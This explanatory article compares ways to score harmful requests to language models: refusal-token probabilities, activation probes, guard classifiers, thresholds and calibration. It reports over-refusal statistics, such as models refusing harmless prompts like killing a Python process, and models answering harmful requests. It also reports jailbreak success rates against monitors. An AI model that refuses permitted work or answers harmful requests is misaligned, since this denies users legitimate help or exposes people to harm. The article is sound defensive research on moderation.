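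The words that signal a refusal depend on the model. *SDialog* (2025) reports that "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless ones, "Here", averaged only 0.26. But "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help". In the Qwen refusals above, "sorry" is the third token and "cannot" or "can't" starts at the seventh, so adding up the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Cannot" at the first position would miss nearly all of them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead uses the log-probability of the whole opening "I can't". That opening covers about 88% of refusals by Llama-3.2-3B, but the score's AUC is only 0.764.

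Limited access to the model's probabilities is another obstacle, because a service that reports only the few most likely tokens would usually leave out a word with a probability of 0.0004.

### Fitting a regression to every first token

Choosing refusal words by hand ignores almost all of the model's vocabulary. The full method in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, called MULI, learns from labelled prompts which tokens matter. It first converts the probability of each token t into log-odds and standardises them, by subtracting the average over the training prompts and dividing by the standard deviation. The score is a weighted sum of the results, z:

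score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that toxic prompts score high and others low. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them close to zero, which helps because there are far more tokens than training prompts. Hu and colleagues trained on 4,698 harmless and 384 toxic prompts from ToxicChat and tested on another 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic ones. The table shows recall at four false-positive rates.

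| False-positive rate | MULI | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 86.2% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| 0.01% | 24.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the three catch fairly similar shares of toxic prompts, but at 0.1% MULI catches seven or eight times as many as the others. If the rates at 0.1% held for the service with a million requests a day, 1,000 of them malicious, MULI would catch 425 malicious requests and raise 999 false alarms, a precision of 30%. Llama Guard would catch about 53 with the same number of false alarms, a precision of 5%.

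The last two rows depend on very few prompts. A rate of 0.1% allows four false alarms among 4,721 harmless prompts, and a rate of 0.01% allows none. A threshold just above the highest of 4,721 harmless scores would, on average, flag about 0.02% of new harmless requests of the same kind, which is twice the stated rate. An operator who wants to guarantee 0.01% needs a much larger sample of harmless traffic.

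MULI's lead also depends on the data. Its recall at a 0.1% false positive rate was 66.9% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, compared with 63.7% for OpenAI's service. When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on ToxicChat and tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, its recall dropped to 31.3%.

Logarithms are essential. With raw probabilities as inputs, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 81% to 1%. The recipe and email example suggests why. The two probabilities differ by only 0.0196, while those of common opening words vary much more, but their log-odds, −7.8 and −3.9, are far apart.

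Hu and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that MULI detects the model's suppressed tendency to refuse, a claim they come close to making. Models that resisted attacks better gave better detectors, and in the version trained on all the ToxicChat prompts, "Unable" and "Cannot" had weights in the top 1%. But "Sorry" fell in the range where weights are usually close to zero. They also built a detector on GPT-2, a 2019 model without safety tuning, and its recall at a 0.1% false positive rate was 9.4%, higher than Llama Guard's. GPT-2 was never trained to refuse, so its first-token probabilities must carry other information, presumably about the topic.

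### Comparing whole openings

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses the model's confidence in its first token, whatever that token is. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method in which developers train the model to begin every refusal with a special token and use that token's probability as the score. Developers then don't have to choose which words signal a refusal, but they do have to retrain the model.

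The most developed successor comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*. They compare how likely the model is to open with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and with an agreement, such as "Of course":

score = average log-probability per token of the refusal openings − the same average for the agreement openings

If a refusal opening has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and an agreement opening has −2.0, the score is the difference, 1.5. The system appends each opening to the request and reads off the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate the openings. The system has already stored the computation for the request, so it only has to process the few added tokens. On eight open models, this took 3 to 15 milliseconds per request.

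Hand-written openings are unreliable. On Qwen3-8B they gave an AUC of 0.299, which means that harmless requests usually scored higher than harmful ones. Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, so it may not begin with the words of an answer. Yang and colleagues therefore search for openings automatically, using a few dozen labelled prompts. They keep the token sequences whose probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. Using these sequences raised the AUC on Qwen3-8B to 0.840. Openings found for reasoning models worked poorly on conversational models, and vice versa, so the search had to be repeated for each kind of model.

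With openings found by search, the best of the eight models reached an average F1 of 86.1 over five test sets, slightly above the 85.6 of the best guard models. On WildGuardTest, whose prompts are often adversarial, the same model scored 81.5, while the guards WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B scored about 89. The method is therefore a low-compute substitute for a guard on ordinary harmful requests, but it is weaker when users disguise them.

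### Asking the model for a verdict

The operator can also ask the model directly whether a request is harmful. The prompt contains an instruction, a definition of harm, the request, and a fixed format for the reply. The operator can read the result in three ways.

One method is to ask the model for a one-word verdict. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4o to reply "Toxic" or "Not Toxic" and got a recall of 71.8% at a false-positive rate of 1.4% on ToxicChat, where MULI reached 86.7% at the same rate. A one-word verdict leaves no threshold to adjust, so an operator who needs a lower false-positive rate has to rewrite the instruction, which may not work.

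When the model states its risk score as a number, such as 85 out of 100, the operator can adjust the threshold, but only in steps. Suppose the model answers in multiples of ten and gives 90 to 2% of harmless requests and 100 to none. The operator can then choose a false-positive rate of 2% or zero, but nothing in between.

If the service exposes token probabilities, the operator can compute a continuous score from those of the two verdicts, using the same formula that turns a guard model's "safe" and "unsafe" logits into a score. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared this score with the number the model states, using three open models and three sets of prompts. The stated number had the lower average squared error in all nine combinations, but the margin ranged from very large (0.038 against 0.263 for Gemma 2 on one set) to negligible (0.373 against 0.375 for Llama 3 on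 another).

That result is a reason to test the numbers a model states before dismissing them. It doesn't show which method ranks requests better, because a score on the wrong scale can have a large squared error even if it orders the requests perfectly. The comparison also used an unusual target, the share of the model's own answers that a judge considered unsafe.

A general-purpose model can be good at judging whether a prompt is harmful. When Yang and colleagues asked their eight models this about each prompt, the average F1 ranged from 82.9 to 86.7, about the level of the dedicated guards. Prefix probing did slightly better on three of the eight, although they had treated direct questioning as the upper limit on what any method could extract from a model.

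### Predicting how often the answers will be unsafe

The unusual target is the main idea of ProbGuard, which appeared in August 2026. Counting refusals measures what the model declines to write, whereas Huang and colleagues estimate how often it goes on to write something unsafe. They train a guard model for this in five steps:

1. Give a prompt to the model that needs protection, let it write the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer, and record the 50 most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities.
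2. Let the model finish the answer 16 separate times from that point, with at most 512 tokens each.
3. Have a judge model label each finished answer. The target is the unsafe share, so 4 unsafe answers out of 16 give a target of 0.25.
4. Convert the recorded probabilities into input for the guard. A language model represents each token as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and ProbGuard averages the vectors of the 50 candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Each step of the answer becomes one vector.
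5. Train the guard, in the main version a copy of Qwen3-8B, to predict the target from the prompt and these vectors.

In deployment, the guard reads the prompt and the probabilities from the first ten or so tokens of the answer, with no sampling, and the system can stop the answer there. On the researchers' hardware, it processed 1,000 cases in 36 seconds. The operator needs the protected model's token probabilities and has to run a second model, so this method adds more overhead than MULI.

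ProbGuard's average squared error ranged from 0.004 to 0.069 across the nine combinations. Averaged over all nine, its squared error was 80% lower than that of the best of 13 alternatives, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 72% lower. ShieldHead, a probe, had a slightly lower ECE in one combination. For Qwen3-8B on the prompt set PKU, ProbGuard's squared error was 0.014, so its predictions typically missed the target by about 0.12.

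The target is only an estimate. With 16 samples instead of 128, it was typically off by 0.07, and 3.6% of prompts switched between safe and unsafe. The judge also makes errors. On one test it labelled 5.8% of safe answers unsafe, so a prompt with only safe answers would get an average target of about 0.06 instead of zero.

This target measures how often the model's answers are harmful, so even a perfect prediction of it would not be an intent score. If someone asks for help with a murder and the model refuses all 16 times, the target is 0. If a student asks an innocent chemistry question and half of the answers contain dangerous details, the target is 0.5. This also makes the comparison with ordinary guards rather unfair, because a guard that correctly labels the murder request unsafe is counted as making a large error.

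Huang and colleagues also tested whether ProbGuard could stop jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B. After ten tokens, it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful prompts, and from 38% to 0.7% on another. With Llama Guard 3, the rates were 3.7% and 1.2%. Both sets contained only harmful prompts, so these figures don't measure how many harmless answers ProbGuard would interrupt.

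### Reading the activations with a probe

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To build one, an engineer runs labelled requests through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits the probe's weights. The model stays unchanged. Because the model already computes the activations when it processes a request, the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic uses one as the first stage of its two-stage system.

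Only someone who runs the model can do this. A probe also belongs to a single model, because another model's activations mean something else.

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a multilayer, not strictly linear, classifier on the activations of a model's last layer, using about 38,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers. They wanted a score for every token but had labels only for whole texts, and most words in an unsafe text are harmless. They therefore first gave each token the label of its text, then gradually adjusted that label during training according to whether the token's activations were closer to those typical of safe or of unsafe tokens.

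With Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, ShieldHead had an average F1 of 79.3 on three sets of prompts, compared with 78.0 for the best guard models. It took 0.4 milliseconds per token to produce a score, while an 8-billion-parameter model took 48 milliseconds to write one. Using five extra layers instead of one raised F1 on prompts by 4.7 points. On one set of answers, F1 was 88.5 with Gemma 2 9B but only 76.7 with Llama 3.1 8B.

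Many probes do much worse on data unlike their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets but fell sharply on new sets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections.

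The researchers argue that the probes had learned phrasing and vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well on the original datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions, the probe flagged 4%.

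The training data probably explain much of the difference from ShieldHead. If all harmful examples are blunt questions and all harmless ones are polite instructions, a probe can tell them apart by bluntness alone without learning anything else. Wang and colleagues used small sets with this kind of flaw, while ShieldHead's training set was larger and more varied, although Xuan and colleagues themselves caution that much of it was synthetic.

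David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, designed the stricter test routine in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They left out each of nine datasets with malicious prompts in turn, trained a probe on the other data and tested it on the dataset left out. They also tried following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of this instruction. The system then deletes the instruction, so the answer the user gets doesn't change.

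This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the AUC was already near its maximum. An instruction to sort the input into two undefined classes, "A" and "B", worked almost as well on Llama and Gemma. An irrelevant remark about the ocean did not help on Llama. Asking the model to classify the input seems to help more than defining the classes. David and Fomin stress that the gain is in ranking, so the scores still need calibration.

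### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A probe could detect that a request is harmful or only that the model is about to refuse it, and the difference matters when the model refuses wrongly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the whole input. The second position comes slightly later because chat systems add a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn.

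The informative cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmless requests it would refuse and harmful requests it would answer. At the end of the user's message, the activations for these requests grouped with those of other requests by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model would refuse it.

To test whether the difference affected behaviour, Zhao and colleagues calculated two directions. They got a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations of harmless requests from those of harmful ones, and a refusal direction by subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones at the later position. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They then asked a model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a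 harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This is fairly good evidence that judging a request harmful and refusing it are distinct, at least in small models from 2023 and 2024, though the two still go together on most requests. It also implies that asking for a verdict and measuring refusal use different information, and that a probe's position matters, because a probe at the very end of the input, a common choice, may be measuring refusal.

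Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from 200 examples. It checks whether the model's activations at the end of the user's message are closer to the average for the harmful examples or the average for the harmless ones. Latent Guard was right on 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3. On harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered, Latent Guard was right 94% of the time with Llama 2 but only 59% with Llama 3 and 55% with Qwen2.

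### When refusal and danger come apart

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. A model without web access may answer a question about today's weather with "I can't check live data", which starts with the same words as a refusal to help with a burglary. Suppose 0.5% of the harmless requests in the running example ask for something the model cannot do. The model would then refuse 4,995 harmless requests a day, about five times the number of malicious requests. An operator can reduce the problem by training on examples of such refusals labelled harmless, as MULI's regression would allow, or by using a special refusal token for each reason.

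Harmless requests that sound dangerous are harder to deal with. For example, the test set XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, while ShieldHead reached an F1 of 95.1 on the whole test set. MULI made similar mistakes on ToxicChat, where "Tell me something risque" was one of the highest-scoring harmless prompts.

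Even a low rate of wrong refusals can make most refusals wrong when few requests are malicious. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* used 11,000 labelled answers, in which Llama-3.2-3B refused 1.2% of harmless prompts and failed to refuse 37.3% of harmful ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million daily requests were malicious, the model would refuse 627 malicious requests and almost 12,000 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its refusals would be correct. A probe for harmfulness might catch some of these errors, since Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for wrongly refused requests still resembled those for harmless ones.

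A new version of the model can also lower the score without any change in the requests. Suppose a model refuses a question about bypassing a car's immobiliser in 93 of 100 attempts. Its successor, trained to give limited safe answers where it can, refuses in 20 and gives a general overview in the other 80. The refusal probability drops from 0.93 to 0.20, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would stop flagging the question, although the person asking and the possible harm are the same. First-token scores would probably fall as well, because a general overview opens like any other helpful answer. An operator who uses either score therefore has to run a fixed set of labelled requests through each new version and refit the threshold before switching to it.

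## Getting a score from a separate safety classifier

Updating the main model does not change the score that a separate classifier gives a request. The operator can also choose the classifier's size, its training data and sometimes the policy it applies. But the operator has to run a second program on every request. The operator also has to find out how the classifier produces its score, because some designs give a finely graded score and others give little more than a yes or no.

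### From a policy and a request to a number

Guard models like Llama Guard are themselves language models. They score a request in four steps:

1. The system fills a template with the written policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge the user's last message.
2. The guard reads the template in one forward pass, which means that the text goes through the model's layers once and the model writes nothing.
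3. At the last position, where the reply would begin, the system reads the logits of "unsafe" (u) and "safe" (s).
4. The softmax turns these two logits into the score.

Written in terms of the gap between the logits, the softmax formula for two labels becomes shorter:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

Suppose someone asks how to open a door lock without the key, and the policy prohibits only planning a burglary. The guard might compute u = −1.0 and s = 2.0, which gives a score of 0.05. If the operator then adds "instructions for defeating locks" to the policy, the same request might get u = 1.5 and s = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.73. The score is the probability of a verdict under one policy text, so a threshold that worked with the old text may not work with the new one.

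*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses this formula in a guard that lets the operator change the threshold with each request. Its suggested thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to logit gaps of −0.85, 0 and 0.85. If a guard gives nearly every request a gap above 5 or below −5, all three thresholds lead to almost the same decisions.

Very large gaps are also easy to measure badly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which is about checking AI agents' stored memories rather than safety, describes precautions that also apply to guards. The researchers read the 100 most likely tokens, so that the losing verdict is less likely to be missing. They record the log-odds as well as the probability, and if neither verdict word appears, they count an error instead of assigning a middle score. With Gemma, the losing verdict usually fell outside even this list. A closer check of 120 cases found that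 it had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a gap of 23. At gaps this large, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the winning probability to 1, so requests with gaps of 20 and 30 would appear tied by probability alone.

### Classifiers that don't write words

*HarmAug-Guard*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla's any-guardrail library, describes a much smaller kind of classifier. The model, also called HarmAug-Guard, has 435 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while many guards have 7 billion or more. Its output layer computes two logits, one for safe and one for unsafe, and the softmax turns them into a score. Because the model doesn't generate text, no probability goes to other tokens and there is no reply to parse. The default threshold is 0.5, which the operator can change. HarmAug-Guard's developers trained it to imitate a larger safety model. It doesn't take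 a policy as input, so an operator who wants different rules has to retrain it.

Retraining such a classifier needn't take much data. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters and separate output layers for harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers. Its average F1 on public test sets was 82.9, compared with 82.05 for a guard three times its size that reasons before each verdict. LeanGuard still scored 81.4 when trained on a quarter of the data, and 80.6 when 30% of the training labels were deliberately corrupted. It matched the larger guard even when it read only 512 tokens of each input, but the test items are mostly short or reveal the harmful part early. In a long conversation, that limit could cut off the evidence.

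Hosted moderation services, such as OpenAI's omni-moderation, run on the provider's computers and return a score for each category, like violence or self-harm. The operator sees no logits but can set a threshold for each category. False alarms add up across categories, so if ten categories each flag a different 0.2% of harmless requests, the service flags 2% of them in total.

A single threshold is unlikely to suit every category. *PGuard* (2026) lists separately fitted thresholds for dozens of categories, ranging from 10% to 99%. The thresholds also depend on the guard's design. For requests in one cybersecurity category, three versions of the guard built for the same language model had thresholds of 87%, 80% and 30%. An operator who replaces a guard therefore can't keep the old thresholds.

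Some guards apply a policy that the operator writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, and reasons about the request before giving a verdict. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of guards. The policy contains definitions, nine groups of prohibited content, exceptions for news, fiction and education, and six examples. Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 also accept the operator's criteria, and Granite Guardian can answer with or without reasoning.

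An operator can change the rules for these models in minutes, but a model may not follow the new policy. One test is to add a harmless subject, such as gardening, to the prohibited list and see whether scores for gardening questions rise. The comparison by Artificial Analysis didn't test this, because it ran its 7,232 prompts through each guard with one fixed policy or template. It also reduced every reply to safe or unsafe, so it can't show how a guard would perform at another threshold. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which produces several of the guards tested.

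### When a tool returns only a verdict

WildGuard, an open safety classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, outputs text verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. Mozilla's library returns these verdicts but leaves the score empty because, according to its page *WildGuard*, the model produces yes/no verdicts "rather than a calibrated risk probability".

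That is a reason not to call the number a calibrated probability, but an engineer can still obtain it. WildGuard's weights are public, so the engineer can run the model and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the position of the first verdict. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report calibration errors for WildGuard, which they could calculate only from such probabilities. They found its scores better calibrated than those of most of the guards they tested.

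The library as it stands leaves out the score, so users can't raise the threshold when a classifier flags too many harmless prompts. In Mozilla's own tests, WildGuard and HarmAug-Guard had nearly the same F1 on OpenAI's moderation data (0.816 and 0.815). But on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, WildGuard had a false-positive rate of 79%, compared with 29% for HarmAug-Guard. With access to WildGuard's probabilities, an operator might lower its false-positive rate by raising the threshold.

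### Whether Qwen3Guard can have a threshold

Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which policies differ. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), strict mode counts these cases as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. In the results Wang and Li list for the 8-billion-parameter version, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat test set but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. The technical report's averages use whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator can't choose the mode this way for live traffic, because the right labels are unknown.

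Wang and Li, who develop a competing guard called OpenGuardrails, claim that these two modes are the only control and that Qwen3Guard "cannot perform continuous calibration of sensitivity". They argue that OpenGuardrails puts its verdict in the first token of the reply, while Qwen3Guard's reply begins "Safety: Safe" or "Safety: Unsafe", so its first token is the same for every request and carries no information.

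The classifier's reply starts with a fixed opening, and the verdict comes right after it. An engineer can therefore add "Safety:" to the end of the input and read the logits for the next token. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) score other models this way in *Reasoning's Razor*, appending the beginning of the expected reply and reading the probabilities of the possible labels. If a label has several tokens, the engineer has to compare the labels at the first token where they differ.

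With three labels, the engineer also has to decide which labels' probabilities to add up. Suppose the logits are 1.0 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and −0.5 for "unsafe". The softmax gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. A loose score counts only "unsafe", which gives 0.12, while a strict score adds "controversial", which gives 0.45. Qwen3Guard would output "safe" in either mode, but an operator using the strict score with a threshold of 0.4 would flag the request.

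Lek and colleagues' results show that this score contains useful information. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds, and Qwen3Guard had the highest average of 13 guards. On ToxicChat its AUPRC was 89.8 out of 100, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 68.9. With an AUPRC that high, some threshold must give an F1 of about 75 or more, so the score ranked the prompts well but 0.5 was a poor threshold.

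Part of the claim still holds, because reading the verdict token doesn't let an operator rewrite Qwen3Guard's categories for each request, which OpenGuardrails allows. Reading the token also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company that buys the guard as a service may not have.

### Guards that reason first

Some newer guards write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which is meant to help them judge difficult cases better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, with ResponseGuard, which gives only a label. Both read text and images. GuardReasoner-VL has 3 billion parameters and ResponseGuard has 2 billion. Both were trained on the same public collection of about 123,000 examples, but ResponseGuard's training left out the written reasoning.

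ResponseGuard condenses the request, the answer and any image into one vector. It compares this vector with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the guard divides it by 0.2 before computing the score. If the vector's similarity is 0.6 to every harmful reference and 0.2 to every safe one, the scaled gap between them is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2, and the score is 0.88. The scaled gap always lies between −10 and 10, which limits how extreme the score can be.

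| | ResponseGuard (label only) | GuardReasoner-VL (reasons first) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on answers | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| F1 on requests | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| F1 on requests, text only | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Median time per verdict | 0.068 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after Na rescaled its scores with a single fitted number. GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard, gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. When Na limited the false-positive rate to 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard, so this result shows that GuardReasoner-VL does badly at a strict threshold, but not how much better ResponseGuard does.

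An operator can also use a graded score to set aside uncertain cases. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% on the half about which it was most confident. It is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. That threshold would be unusable on ordinary traffic, where most answers are harmless.

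Na tested one reasoning guard on one family of test sets, and the two guards compared differ in more than reasoning. In the earlier LeanGuard study, LeanGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a text-only reasoning guard, but Na points out that those two guards also have different architectures.

Chegini and colleagues ran the better-controlled test, using the same model with and without reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it on nine sets of requests and answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy.

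### Why reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

A guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict bases the verdict partly on that reasoning. Suppose that for some borderline request, 70% of the possible reasoning chains conclude that the request is harmful, and the verdict agrees with the chain 99.9% of the time. The overall probability of "unsafe" is 0.70, but the system runs only one chain, so it records a score of either 0.999 or 0.001. The score is computed from the logits after the chain is written, so it doesn't reflect the chance that another chain would have reached the opposite conclusion.

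In this example, averaging the scores from several chains would recover the 0.70, but it would probably help less in practice. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL write new chains for the same inputs, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed. Most inputs get the same verdict from every chain, presumably including many that the guard gets wrong.

Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token to read the verdict probabilities, and found that the scores became more extreme as the reasoning continued. For one harmless request, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability across all false alarms also rose, but some of that rise is a selection effect, since a request counts as a false alarm only if its final score is high. Better evidence that reasoning makes scores more extreme is that the same model's scores clustered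 near 0 and 1 with reasoning and mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.7 without it.

Extreme scores are the biggest problem when the operator wants few false alarms. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the guard caught 76.9% of harmful items and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. To reach a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold enough to remove about 14 of every 15 false alarms. If the flagged items were in random order, recall would fall by the same factor, to 5%. It actually fell to 13.8%, so the scores contained only a little information about which flags were correct. Rescaling the scores later can't fix this, because it doesn't change their order.

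However, reasoning helped the model QwQ-32B on one test set, CovidQA, for the related task of detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, the model had a false-positive rate of only 2.4% at the default threshold, so it had few false alarms to remove to reach 1%. Reasoning may therefore do no harm, or even help, when the guard is already accurate on harmless items.

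Reasoning also helped when QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number. On the safety test sets, average recall at the same strict setting rose from 10.0% to 15.5%. But scores from the verdict tokens still gave higher recall, at 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though scoring without reasoning usually remained better. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked well for detecting unsupported answers, with a recall of 79.2% on CovidQA. They show results for averaging only on that task, so an operator would have to test it on requests.

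### Asking which label explains the text better

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, assumes each label in turn and measures how well the text fits it, whereas most guards read the text and predict a label. It uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word.

To score a request, the system hides about 15% of its tokens and has the model predict them twice, once with the label "unsafe" visible and once with "safe". It adds up the log-probabilities of the actual tokens in each case and scales the sums up to the length of the whole request. It repeats this with three different selections of hidden tokens, averages the results, and takes the difference:

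gap = estimated log-probability of the request given "unsafe" − the same given "safe"

Suppose a request has 20 tokens and the system hides 3. The hidden tokens' log-probabilities add up to −1.8 under "unsafe" and −2.1 under "safe". The difference is 0.3, and scaling it by 20/3 gives a gap of 2.0, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.88. That conversion assumes that harmful and harmless requests are equally common, so these scores, like Llama Guard's, would need correcting for the low prevalence of harmful requests in ordinary traffic.

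The researchers compared 13 guards on public test sets. The table shows six of them, with all values multiplied by 100.

| Guard | F1 | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 92.7 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 32.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 92.7 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 82.3 | 90.6 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 35.3 |
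| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 87.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 84.1 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 168.7 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An item contributes 0.69 to the average's sum if p is 0.5, and 6.9 if p is 0.001. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is close to Qwen3Guard's, but its negative log-likelihood is three and a half times as high, so some of its errors must be extremely confident. Llama Guard 4 writes no reasoning before its verdict, so reasoning can't be the only cause of extreme scores.

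LLaDA-Guard has the best F1 and the best values on all three measures of probability, but its lead in F1 over WildGuard is negligible, and Qwen3Guard ranks the items better. LLaDA-Guard's calibration also varies between test sets, with an ECE of 1.9% on one set of answers and 16.0% on OpenAI's moderation data, where Llama Guard 3 had 7.1%.

It is less clear that the unusual method explains the good calibration. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, its average AUPRC on five test sets fell from 91.6 to 88.9. But the model had been trained to reconstruct text, so this comparison favours reconstruction, and the researchers don't report calibration for the direct version. LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation, since it makes six predictions per request, using three selections of hidden tokens under each of two labels. The researchers tested it only in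 English and without custom policies.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Computation per request | How to change the policy | Adjustable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (HarmAug-Guard, LeanGuard) | One pass through a small model | Retrain | Yes |
| Guard read at its verdict token (Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard) | One pass through a larger model | Edit the text for some, retrain others | Yes, with access to token probabilities |
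| Hosted moderation service | One call to the provider | Ignore some categories or change their thresholds | Yes, for each category |
| Guard that reasons about a supplied policy (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Often hundreds of generated tokens | Edit the text | Possibly little use at low false-positive rates |
| LLaDA-Guard | Six predictions by a larger model | Retrain | Yes |

An operator's options depend on access to the classifier's probabilities. An operator who can run an open model can read a graded score from any of the designs, even if the accompanying software doesn't return one. One who receives only verdicts has to accept the threshold the provider chose.

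At the speeds Na measured, ResponseGuard would take 19 hours on one graphics processor to check a million requests one at a time. GuardReasoner-VL would need about 117 processors to check that many in a day. Batching requests would reduce both figures, but a user would still wait ten seconds for GuardReasoner-VL unless the system ran it alongside the main model.

A small classifier therefore suits a service with stable rules and heavy traffic. If the rules change every week or differ between customers, a guard that reads a policy is more practical, and the operator should first try one that can answer without reasoning. A reasoning guard makes more sense for the few requests that a faster classifier has flagged. Its better accuracy on requests can help there, and a reviewer can check its written explanation.

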